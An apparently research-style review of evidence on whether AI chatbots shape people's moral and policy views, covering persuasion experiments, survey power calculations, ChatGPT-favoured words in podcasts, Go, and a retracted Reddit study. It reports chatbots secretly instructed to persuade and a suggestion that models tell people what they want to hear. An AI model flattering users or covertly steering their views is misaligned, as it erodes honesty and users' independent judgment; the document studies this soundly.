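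The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the neutral ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict. The ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed about the same, and the researchers took this as a sign that the persuasion had lasted. But ratings that drop at once and stay down can end up in the same place as ratings that drift down slowly, so the test of a lasting effect is to compare the changes from first ratings to third. The researchers' check compared first ratings with second ones, and second with third. The persuaded ratings fell by 0.67 points between the first session and the last. If the high neutral ratings fell by half a point over the same period, only 0.17 points of that drop would be attributable to the chatbot.

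The paper's summary also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks. Average ratings moved a little further in the chatbot's direction, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the chat. With so few people, the experiment cannot show whether the effect grew, shrank or stayed the same.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), the effect disappeared within the same session. This experiment came closer to ordinary chatbot use, because the models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything. In each of three rounds, 200 US adults read about someone's real dilemma, wrote that person advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. In the second round only, 150 of the participants first discussed the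 dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the dilemma's main considerations.

The researchers used a questionnaire with a six-point scale to calculate how much more weight people gave to personal goals, such as success and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. After the conversations, this difference had moved towards personal goals by 0.31 to 0.43 points more in the three chatbot groups than in the group that only read the summary. On the next task, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the chatbot groups were within 0.1 points of the comparison group. The session typically took about half an hour.

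The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the temporary shift. The questionnaire measured people's general priorities rather than their verdicts on the dilemmas, which might have shown a different pattern.

These results fit together if a conversation mainly affects people's judgments of the case they discussed. Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues asked about the same cases two weeks later and found changes. Rahman and colleagues asked about a new case after a few minutes and found almost no change. The results may also differ because the first two teams used chatbots that argued for a view, while the third told its chatbots not to. An experiment could separate these explanations by having chatbots argue for a view and then, two weeks later, asking participants about both the cases they discussed and new ones.

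### Changing a view without adopting the model's

A conversation with a chatbot can change someone's view in two ways. The person may adopt the chatbot's position, or may think the issue through and reach a new conclusion, which may differ from the chatbot's. Suppose average support for a policy on a 100-point scale is 50 among people who do not discuss it, 60 among those who discuss it with a chatbot that favours it, and 52 among those who discuss it with one that opposes it. The two chatbot groups average 56, so discussion itself raised support by six points. The chatbot's position moved support four points up or down from 56.

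In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 US adults to the rules chatbot, the consequences chatbot or no chatbot. Their average consequences scores were −0.59, 0.62 and 0.01 respectively. The average of the two chatbot groups is almost the same as that of the group without a chatbot, so the chatbot's position explains nearly all of the difference and discussion itself explains almost none. The average rules scores were 0.45, −0.28 and −0.18. Compared with no chatbot, the rules chatbot raised this score by 0.63, while the consequences chatbot lowered it by only 0.10.

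The same people then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, including legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. The researchers estimated that the rules chatbot lowered support for ten of them by raising people's rules scores. The largest estimated effect was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion. The consequences chatbot had no such effect on any of the policies. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between groups, because the experiment randomised which chatbot each person talked to, but not how much their rules score rose. People whose scores rose most may have differed in other ways that also made them wary of new policies.

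Most chatbots are not instructed to defend a moral theory. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied models that acted only as discussion partners. They randomly assigned 4,088 US adults to one of six models from different companies and one of 12 policy topics, including taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

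The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree and then answers the same questions again. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations with AI models. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the pattern came from discussing the topic rather than from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

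The six models did not differ overall in how they changed people's views, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. If the models' positions differed and people had been adopting them, people's views should have moved in different directions depending on the model. The results therefore fit the idea that people mostly responded to facts and arguments that any informed discussion would have raised.

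They are also consistent with the six models leaning the same way. Hewitt and colleagues note that political biases tend to be similar across models. The experiment did not give people opposite advice, so it cannot show whether people moved toward a position the models shared or changed their views because the conversations made them think. Either way, AI influenced these people, since they would not otherwise have had the conversation. But a change in someone's view after talking to a chatbot does not show that the person adopted the chatbot's position.

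People's views became more alike in deliberative polls, but not after the conversations with AI models. The spread of opinion grew slightly after those conversations, although the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance. The researchers suggested that models may tell people what they want to hear more often than human opponents do.

Some people even move away from a chatbot's position. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that favoured lower US defence spending, favoured higher spending or stayed neutral. All three used the same facts. On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured lower spending became firmer in their original view, as did more than half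 of liberals who talked to the one that favoured higher spending.

The results are less certain than they appear, partly because the researchers excluded 178 of the 514 people recruited. Those people had connection problems, sent too few messages or did not finish the survey. If people who disliked their chatbot's arguments were more likely to quit, those who remained were easier to persuade than the whole group. Some people who seemed to resist may only have been wavering. Still, an average shift towards a chatbot's position can include many people who moved the other way.

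### From the laboratory to the public

These experiments show that AI models can change moral and policy judgments. How much they have changed public opinion depends on how many people discuss an issue with a model and how far each person moves. A reasonable starting estimate for each person is three points on a 100-point scale. Smithsonian Magazine reports that when chatbots argued for the opposing candidate in a US election, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about ten points.

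Suppose 10% of the public discusses a moral issue with a chatbot in a given year and the rest have no contact with its views. If those who discuss it move three points towards the chatbot's position and stay there, then:

*change in the public's average = 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points*

A researcher who surveys a new random sample of 1,000 people before and after that year could not detect this. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, then:

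*standard error of the change = √(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000) ≈ 1.3 points*

Sampling error alone would often produce a difference of one or two points in either direction. Each survey would need about 157,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 points. A survey that finds no change in public opinion is therefore weak evidence that AI had no influence, because chatbots could have changed the views of one person in ten without any ordinary poll showing it.

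The average would move even less if chatbots pushed people in different directions. The chatbot Teng and colleagues used made some people stricter and others more lenient. If a chatbot moved half its users up by three points and the other half down by three, the public's average would stay the same, and even a perfect survey of averages would not detect the effect.

The same calculation limits how much of a large convergence a researcher can credit to AI. Suppose the public's average has moved ten points towards a model's position. If 10% of people discussed the issue with a chatbot and each moved three points as a result, AI accounts for 0.3 of those ten points. If everyone had done so, AI would account for three points.

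The true effect could be larger than three points per person because people can discuss the same issue with an AI many times. If each monthly conversation moves someone three points and half of the accumulated effect remains by the next, the total approaches six points (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). People who change their minds may also persuade their friends, which experiments that study each person alone don't measure. AI models may also be unusually good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI models persuaded people more than expert human persuaders did in text conversations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

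There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory. Most of these experiments paid people to consider a question the researchers had chosen, and several used chatbots secretly instructed to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people in the UK were harder to persuade on policy issues when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In everyday use, people may also mostly consult chatbots on questions where they already agree with the answer.

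Even the more generous assumptions leave most of a ten-point change unexplained. If 10% of the public had monthly conversations with the model and each person moved six points, the average would move 0.6 points. AI could account for the other 9.4 points only if those people spread their new views very widely, or if far more than 10% of the public regularly encountered the model's views and moved further than people did in most of these experiments.

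## Distinctive model positions as traces of influence

AI can change many people's moral judgments without noticeably moving a poll average. A researcher may still be able to detect the influence if people adopt a judgment they would hardly ever have reached without a particular model.

Telephone directory publishers used the same idea to catch copying. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas company, added some fictitious listings to its directory. Another publisher, Feist, asked to license Rural's listings for a directory covering 11 telephone areas, and took them anyway when Rural refused. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones.

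The 1,305 genuine matches were weak evidence of copying on their own, because a company that went door to door and accurately recorded what it found could have produced the same entries. Nobody could have found the four fictitious customers that way, so those entries were strong evidence of copying. Rural still lost, because copyright does not protect plain facts such as names and telephone numbers.

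A distinctive position is a moral judgment that a model gives often and that people rarely gave before the model's release. If people start giving it afterwards, the match is better evidence of influence than a match on a common judgment, just as a fictitious listing found in two directories is better evidence of copying than a genuine one.

### Why rare matches count for more

Biologists face a similar problem when they ask whether two species have a common ancestor. Sober (2010), in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin*, compares two similarities. Sharks and dolphins both have torpedo-shaped bodies, but this shape helps any large predator that lives in water, so natural selection could have produced it in each separately. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which are useless to humans. This is hard to explain unless humans inherited them from an ancestor they share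 with monkeys. Darwin called useful similarities "almost valueless" for working out ancestry.

Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, calculated how much the rarity of a trait matters. In their simplest case, *p* is the probability that a species would have the trait anyway, and the likelihood ratio compares common ancestry with separate ancestry:

*likelihood ratio = 1 + s × (1 − p) ÷ p*

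Here *s* is 1 if the two species have just separated, and falls towards zero as they change over time. When *s* is 1, the ratio is 1 ÷ *p*. A shared trait that half of all species would have anyway gives a ratio of 2, and one that only 1% would have gives a ratio of 100. When *s* is 0.5, the ratios fall to 1.5 and about 50.

Useful traits can still be good evidence of common ancestry. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, and biologists treat this as strong evidence even though the code is useful, probably because many other codes would have worked as well, so separate lines of descent would be unlikely to arrive at the same one. Similarly, a model's moral position can be sensible and still leave a recognisable trace of the model's influence, as long as people would rarely have reached it by themselves.

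The same reasoning applies to AI influence. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has influenced a group's moral views, which means odds of 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio (how probable a finding is with AI influence, divided by how probable it is without) gives the updated odds:

| Finding | Probability with influence | Probability without influence | Likelihood ratio | Updated odds | Updated belief |
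|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people hold a common view that the chatbot shares | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 23% |
| People adopt a distinctive position of the chatbot's | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 7.5 | 88% |

People in a group that a chatbot has influenced are less likely to adopt the chatbot's unusual position than to move towards a common view. But adopting the unusual position is far stronger evidence of influence, because it almost never happens without the chatbot.

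The 88% depends heavily on the 0.01 probability that people would have adopted the position without AI. If that probability were 0.1, the ratio would be 3 and the updated belief only 43%. The main task in using a distinctive position as evidence is therefore to show that people would rarely have adopted it without AI.

### The words that ChatGPT favours

The fullest attempt to trace a model's habits in the wider population concerns words, not moral judgments. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; greatly expanded in 2026) examines whether people had begun to use words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in their unscripted speech. Such speech is better evidence than email, where ChatGPT may have written a word that the person has not adopted.

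The researchers found the words by asking several OpenAI models to polish human-written texts and scoring each word by how much more often it appeared afterwards. "Delve" scored highest. After GPT-3.5 edited a set of scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word were about 380 times what they had been. "Showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" also scored highly.

The researchers then collected podcasts published between 2017 and April 2026 and used software to remove those that sounded scripted. This left 824,634 episodes. For each month, they calculated the share of episodes that contained each word.

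A before-and-after comparison would not show how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues estimated this with a synthetic control, which combines several things that an event should not have affected into a stand-in for the one it may have affected:

1. They kept only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They also removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who say "delve" more may say these less.
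2. From the remaining words, they chose the 100 whose use had risen and fallen most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
3. They weighted these words so that their combined use followed the use of "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
4. They used the same weighted combination after the release as an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

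If the combination implied that 1% of episodes would contain "delve" in some month, and 1.44% did, the word would be 44% above its expected level. That was the average in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, with a margin of error running from 22% to 63%. The table shows how the use of "delve" compared with its expected level in four groups of podcasts:

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Six months to April 2026 |
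|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, whose speakers probably met less AI-written text, "delve" was 7% below its expected level in the earlier period.

The researchers ran two sorts of placebo test. In the first, they treated each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured it, and none departed from its expected level as sharply as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts. In the second, they repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all well before the real one. The growth of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most hardly changed at the false dates but accelerated at the real one. The acceleration was greatest when they set the date at September 2023, ten months after the release. We would expect this delay if people took up ChatGPT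 gradually, but it does not rule out some other cause that began in 2023.

Any other explanation would have to account for why these particular words became more common. Of the 36 words, 28 sped up and eight slowed down, and across all 3,535 words in the analysis, those with the highest scores tended to speed up most. Real events can explain many changes in vocabulary, as when the pandemic made people say "vaccine" and the growth of the AI industry made them say "GPU". But these words, like the fictitious listings, have little in common except their source, and it is hard to think of an event other than the arrival of ChatGPT that would lead people to say both "boast" and "meticulous".

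Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the other one 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment shows that a chatbot can pass on its vocabulary without people realising it, though a three-minute delay gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

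The podcast results have some weaknesses. The software that detected scripted speech was right about 90% of the time, so in some of the remaining episodes, people may have been reading out words that ChatGPT wrote. Words that ChatGPT avoids also did not become rarer, as they might have if people were adopting its overall style.

### A rise without a comparison

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for the same trace with a simpler method. They compared word use before and after 2022 in 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six became less common, and the overall rise was too large to be explained by chance. Among 87 synonyms of such words, 42 became more common and 45 less, so people had not simply begun to speak more formally.

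"Delve" became 47% more common in this collection, close to the 44% increase that Yakura and colleagues found. But it occurred only about 80 times in 22 million words, so the rise could have been due to chance. "Realm", another word that researchers often associate with ChatGPT, became significantly less common.

Anderson and colleagues left the cause of the overall rise open. Many of the words had been spreading before ChatGPT's release, and the models may have learned a trend that would have continued without them. There were also separate reasons for some words to spread. "Align" became more common, perhaps because people on technology podcasts were talking about how to align AI with human values.

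Yakura and colleagues' design addresses much of this uncertainty. If a word was already spreading, the synthetic control compares it with other words that were spreading at a similar rate. A trend that began before ChatGPT should also have appeared in the tests that used false release dates. In the experiment, the researchers chose the word "mug" at random, so participants and the chatbot could not have already shared a preference for it. None of this evidence is conclusive alone, but together it makes ChatGPT's influence by far the best explanation for at least part of the rise.

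Moral judgments may not spread as easily as words like "delve," which people can use without thought or consequence. Someone who adopts an unusual moral view may have to defend it to friends or act on it.

### New moves in the game of Go

Players of Go, a board game in which two people compete for territory, had a strong reason to learn from AI because it plays better than they do. In 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) report in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played one of its moves, known as move 37. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses the same move as an example of knowledge that machines had and people did not.

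*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and more new ones. *Computers and chess masters* describes an earlier study that found evidence that AI caused the improvement. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, but Korean players who had no access while in the army did not.

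But a new move did not necessarily come from a program. Players may have copied the programs' moves, or seeing those moves may have led them to question long-standing habits and then find new moves themselves. AI influenced them in both cases, but only copying would leave the programs' own moves as a trace.

Agreement between people and programs is also a poor measure of AI influence in games. Brinkmann and colleagues describe an analysis that replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a modern program would have chosen the same move. Agreement rose over that period, nearly all of which passed before any such program existed. It rose faster after 2017, when one became publicly available, and only this acceleration is evidence of AI influence.

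Even the acceleration could partly reflect good moves people would have found anyway. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the opening moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to what it had been before AlphaGo, and the main families of openings survived. Programs that learned only by playing against themselves had arrived at many of the openings people already preferred.

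If a program can discover human Go openings without learning from people, people can presumably discover some of the program's moves without learning from it. A good Go move helps a player win, much as a torpedo shape helps a predator swim, so strong players often choose the same move because they are skilled. "Delve" has no such advantage over "explore", so it is a better trace of influence.

### What would make a moral position distinctive

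Some moral judgments are like good Go moves, because anyone who thinks carefully about widely shared principles may arrive at them. Others are closer to verbal habits. To use a match as evidence of AI influence, a researcher needs a position that meets four conditions:

1. People rarely took it before the model's release. The researcher needs answers or texts from that time, and they have to come from the group under study. A view that is rare in the whole population may be common among philosophy students.
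2. One family of models takes it often, and others do not. If every company's models share a position, they may have learned it from the same web pages, which people could have read too.
3. People cannot easily infer it from things they already believe. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause needless pain, and then reads that crabs feel pain, may conclude without any help that it is wrong to boil them alive.
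4. The researcher chose it before looking at the data on people. Suppose that each of 100 unusual positions has a 1% chance of spreading for reasons unrelated to AI. The chance that at least one of them spreads is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a researcher who searches through all 100 will probably find a match that means nothing.

A model's position also has to be stable. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". If a position disappears when someone rewords the question, few users will encounter it often enough to adopt it.

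As a hypothetical example that meets these conditions, suppose one company's chatbot regularly tells people that anyone who overhears a secret must admit it within a day. Many people already think they should own up to eavesdropping, so a rise in that general view would be weak evidence of AI influence. But hardly anyone would come up with a one-day deadline on their own. If this chatbot's users began to insist on the deadline and users of other chatbots did not, AI influence would be the obvious explanation.

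### Candidates from moral dilemmas

Some real differences between models and people might serve as distinctive positions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and a representative US sample of 285 people. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good, and others set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule.

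The models were more altruistic than people, but altruism is too common to meet the rarity condition. Most moral traditions recommend it, and many things besides chatbots could lead people to recommend it more often.

The models also showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. This is a weak candidate too, because people already have the same bias. If people came to favour inaction more, they might have learned it from a chatbot or grown more cautious after a war or a financial crisis. As evidence, such a change would be much closer to the top row of the likelihood table than to the bottom one.

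A second study by Cheung and colleagues, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, whatever "no" meant in practice. A model with this bias leans towards silence when asked "Should I report my colleague?" but towards reporting when asked "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" People did not show this bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models' biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas.

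The yes-no bias meets most of the conditions. It was absent in people, at least one model lacked it, and nobody could infer it from a sensible moral principle. But it is a pattern across many answers, and a person who asks a chatbot one question sees only one "no". Users are unlikely to start answering "no" to everything, though they may adopt whichever verdict the wording of their question produced.

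That would still leave a trace, which a researcher could look for in this way:

1. Choose a dilemma, and randomly assign people to ask a chatbot either whether to act or whether to refrain from acting.
2. Later, ask everyone for their own judgment in the same neutral wording, such as a choice between two described options.
3. Repeat the procedure with a model that does not have the bias.

If people's own judgments depended on how they had asked the question, but only when they had used the biased chatbot, its bias must have affected them. An opinion poll could miss this effect entirely, because the bias would push people in opposite directions depending on how they had asked.

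The reasons models give could also be a trace of their influence. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models appeal to autonomy far more often than people do. In terms of odds, the preference is about five to one, compared with 380 to one for "delve". The comparison is rough, because one figure counts mentions and the other counts documents, but it suggests that this trace would be much fainter. Autonomy is also a familiar value that people could come to emphasise for many other reasons, such as a debate about assisted dying.

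A researcher could get more evidence from this candidate by tracking many values at once, as Yakura and colleagues did with words. The researcher could score each of the 60 values in the study of the moral gap by how strongly models prefer it, then check whether the highest-scoring values became more common in people's explanations after ChatGPT's release. The explanations should come from recorded conversations or interviews, because people on internet forums may paste in text that a chatbot wrote.

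None of the studies described so far shows people outside a laboratory adopting a distinctive moral position from a model. Cheung and colleagues found differences between models and people, but these are not evidence that people have since moved towards the models. In the randomised experiments on moral advice, people adopted judgments that researchers had arranged for them to see, many of which were already common. The research on podcasts and on Go found traces of AI influence outside the laboratory, but not on moral positions.

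### Other ways to reach the same position

People who start to take a model's distinctive position might have worked it out for themselves. To see how likely this is, a researcher could ask people who have had little contact with AI to think the question through and discuss it with one another. If almost none of them reach the position, the figure of 0.01 in the likelihood table is reasonable. If one in ten does, the figure should be closer to 0.1, and the evidence of AI influence is ten times weaker.

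People and the model might also have learned the position from the same human source. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest Go players of the twentieth century, criticised a move in a popular opening sequence. According to Beheim, professionals had been playing the move increasingly often and with respectable results, but they stopped playing it shortly afterwards. One admired person can therefore change what many people do as abruptly as any program can. A philosopher or a popular podcaster could change moral views in the same way, and a company could train its model on that person's words.

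Searching for early statements of a model's distinctive position would help detect a human source for it. This is easiest with a model such as OLMo-2, whose training text anyone can inspect. If the search finds a human source, the researcher can compare people who follow that source but do not use the model with people who use the model but do not follow the source. If agreement with the position rises only in the first group, that would count against AI influence.

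Finding a human source would not rule out AI influence, though. Anderson and colleagues suggest that models may have amplified changes in language that were already under way. A chatbot could likewise take a moral view from a small group and repeat it to millions of people who would never have heard of that group. AI would then be responsible for much of the view's spread, even though the group originated it.

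### Spread from person to person

People can pick up a model's position from friends, colleagues or articles without using the model themselves. Yakura and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which people copied the words of those around them. One source that was connected to many people and never changed its word spread that word much further than a speaker with ordinary connections who also never changed words. The word also reached people who had no direct contact with the source.

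This indirect spread counts as AI influence, but it makes the influence harder to measure. If a model's users pass its position on to non-users, both groups may end up giving the same answers, and comparing them will show no effect. Counting the people who adopt the position can also overstate the evidence. If 1,000 people heard it from the same podcast host, they are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, because whether AI influenced them depends on where the host got it.

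Distinctive positions may also disappear quickly as they pass from one person to the next. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with 177 people and a puzzle in which each move on a network won or lost points. In many of the puzzles, the best route began with a large loss, which people tend to avoid. Participants played in chains of eight, and each saw the previous player's solution before attempting the same puzzle. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that would accept early losses. Players did not know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm.

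The person directly after the algorithm scored better than people in the same place in all-human chains, but the advantage soon disappeared. Players copied solutions less faithfully when the solutions required early losses, which players disliked. If people treat moral positions this way, they will tend to drop the ones that seem strangest to them. Those positions would have been the best evidence of influence, so a researcher who waits too long may find only the views that people accepted easily.

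### Avoidance

Once people recognise a trait as typical of AI, they may try to avoid it. "Delve" became well known as a sign of AI-written text, and its use in podcasts began to fall around mid-2024. In the six months to April 2026, its use was 35% below the expected level in the sample from all categories. A researcher who looked only at those months might conclude that ChatGPT had never made the word more popular.

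ChatGPT also changed, and when GPT-5 edited scientific abstracts, it used "delve" slightly less often than people had. People may have said the word less because they were avoiding it, because they no longer saw it in ChatGPT's answers, or both. Avoidance is the more likely explanation for a fall below the expected level, because people who only stopped seeing the word should return to their old habits. Other words common in ChatGPT's writing, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels, perhaps because fewer people had heard that they were signs of AI.

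Moral positions could go through the same cycle. If newspapers reported that one company's chatbot kept bringing up the one-day deadline for admitting to eavesdropping, some people would stop mentioning the deadline to avoid sounding like a chatbot, even though they might still believe in it. Others might reject it because it came from AI, which would also be AI influence, but in the opposite direction. The researcher would need answers from before the publicity, and private answers as well as public ones.

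### Influence that leaves no trace

Looking for distinctive positions won't detect influence that moves people towards views that were already common. If a chatbot raises the share of people who condemn factory farming from 50% to 55%, the people it persuaded look the same as those who already condemned it. This may be the usual kind of influence. In Machidon's tests, leading models gave the majority's verdict on nearly nine in ten simple moral questions, so most views a chatbot could persuade someone to adopt are already widely held.

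Distinctive positions can still be evidence of where these ordinary ones came from. The four fictitious listings in Feist's directory made the other 1,305 matches more suspicious, because a company that copied four entries without checking them had probably copied others. Similarly, if people adopted a model's unusual moral positions, we would have reason to suspect they had adopted some of its ordinary ones too.

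But a model may have influenced people even if they have not adopted its unusual positions. People can often tell when a moral judgment is odd, whereas Feist could not tell the fictitious listings from the genuine ones. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people followed advice that seemed sensible and turned against advice that came with absurd reasons. Someone who treated a chatbot's advice this way could adopt dozens of its ordinary judgments without ever repeating one that a researcher would recognise as the model's.

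## Timing and unequal access to AI

When people adopt a chatbot's ordinary judgments, nothing in the judgments shows where they came from. But researchers may still know when the chatbot became available and who could use it.

A model cannot have caused people's moral judgments to converge with its own if the convergence ended before the model's release. Convergence after the release is much weaker evidence that the model did cause it, because other things happened around the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the US midterm elections and five months after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion.

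People also took up chatbots gradually. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026. The share was 34% a year earlier, and in 2023 it was less than half the 2026 figure. ChatGPT's influence should therefore have built up over years, and a sudden jump in moral opinion in December 2022 would more likely have some other cause.

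### Three ways to use dates

An interrupted time series follows one group. The researcher fits a line to opinion before an AI model's release and extends it to estimate what would have happened without the AI model. The difference between actual opinion after the release and the extended line is the estimated effect.

This works only if opinion would have kept following the line without the model. Suppose the share of people who hold a model's view is 60% in 2019, 55% in 2020, and 50% in every year after that. The best-fitting straight line for 2019 to 2022 falls by 3.5 points a year and predicts 45% for 2023. The actual figure is 50%, so a researcher would report that a model released at the end of 2022 had raised support by five points. But support had levelled off in 2021 and did not change in 2023.

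Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group:

*effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group*

If approval rises from 50% to 58% in a country with access to a chatbot and from 40% to 45% in a country without it, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or three points. The countries can start at different levels, but this method assumes that approval would have risen equally in both without the chatbot. Researchers usually check whether approval moved in parallel before the release, but the trends may still have diverged afterward for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

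Yakura and colleagues, in their study of podcast vocabulary, used placebo dates (false release dates) to test whether an estimate was unusual. If the real release date gives a larger estimate than nearly all the false ones, something probably happened around then. But another event in the same month would give the same result, so the release need not be the cause.

### A break that came from comment length

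*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) retracts a finding that Liu had published three months earlier, in August 2026. The earlier version reported that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users did not. It used comments from 2019 to 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label their own politics.

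Liu measured how alike the comments were by using a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, then calculating how closely the lists matched. Among conservatives in their own forum, similarity had been falling before ChatGPT's release and then stopped. In Liu's interrupted time series analysis, this counted as a break from the trend, and Liu attributed it to AI.

The similarity score mostly reflected how long the comments were. Longer comments scored as more alike whatever they were about, and conservatives' comments shrank from an average of about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, then levelled off. So similarity fell while comments were getting shorter and stopped falling when their length settled, as in the invented example where opinion stopped falling in 2021.

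Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed how large this text-length error was. When they cut the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10, average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a drop eight times the size of the reported break. They also ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group or month. The replacements were unrelated to ChatGPT, but they reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and progressives.

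The November reanalysis covered all 6,056,593 comments. Liu used a language model better suited to comparing meanings, sorted the comments into five bands by length and compared only those in the same band. The estimated shift among conservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations of the monthly scores to 0.13, with a margin of error from −0.21 to 0.48. The difference between conservatives and progressives fell from 2.38 to 0.04.

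Liu also repeated the analysis with more than two thousand other dates in place of ChatGPT's release date. In the August version, the real date ranked at the 50th percentile, meaning half of the arbitrary dates gave a larger shift among conservatives, which was already a strong reason to doubt the finding. With the corrected measure, the real date ranked at the 64th percentile for the conservative shift and the 60th for the difference between the two camps. The date of the *Dobbs* decision ranked at the 68th.

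The starting year also affected the result. When Liu began the series in 2021, conservatives in r/AskConservatives shifted by 0.61 standard deviations, but progressives in the same forum shifted by 0.85. Something may have changed in that forum, but it did not affect conservatives in particular.

The reanalysis does not rule out an effect of ChatGPT on these forums. It had a good chance of detecting a conservative shift of about half a standard deviation, but it could reliably detect a difference between the camps only if that difference was about 3.5 standard deviations or more. It could have missed smaller effects. It also measured how similar the comments were, and people can write similarly while disagreeing about what is right.

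One change survived the correction. The writing of left-wing and right-wing users became more similar between 2019 and 2022. The distance between their average comments shrank by 88% in r/AskConservatives and by 69% in r/AskALiberal, and a length placebo did not reproduce this. After ChatGPT's release, the distance stayed flat in one forum and grew slightly in the other. A researcher who compared only 2019 with 2025 would have found strong convergence and might have credited it to ChatGPT. Liu did not test what caused the convergence, but it happened before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT could not have caused it.

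Researchers who study moral opinion through written answers could make the same mistake. If people's explanations of their verdicts seem to grow more alike, or more like a model's, researchers should first check whether the explanations have changed in length. Otherwise, they could mistake longer answers for shared moral reasoning.

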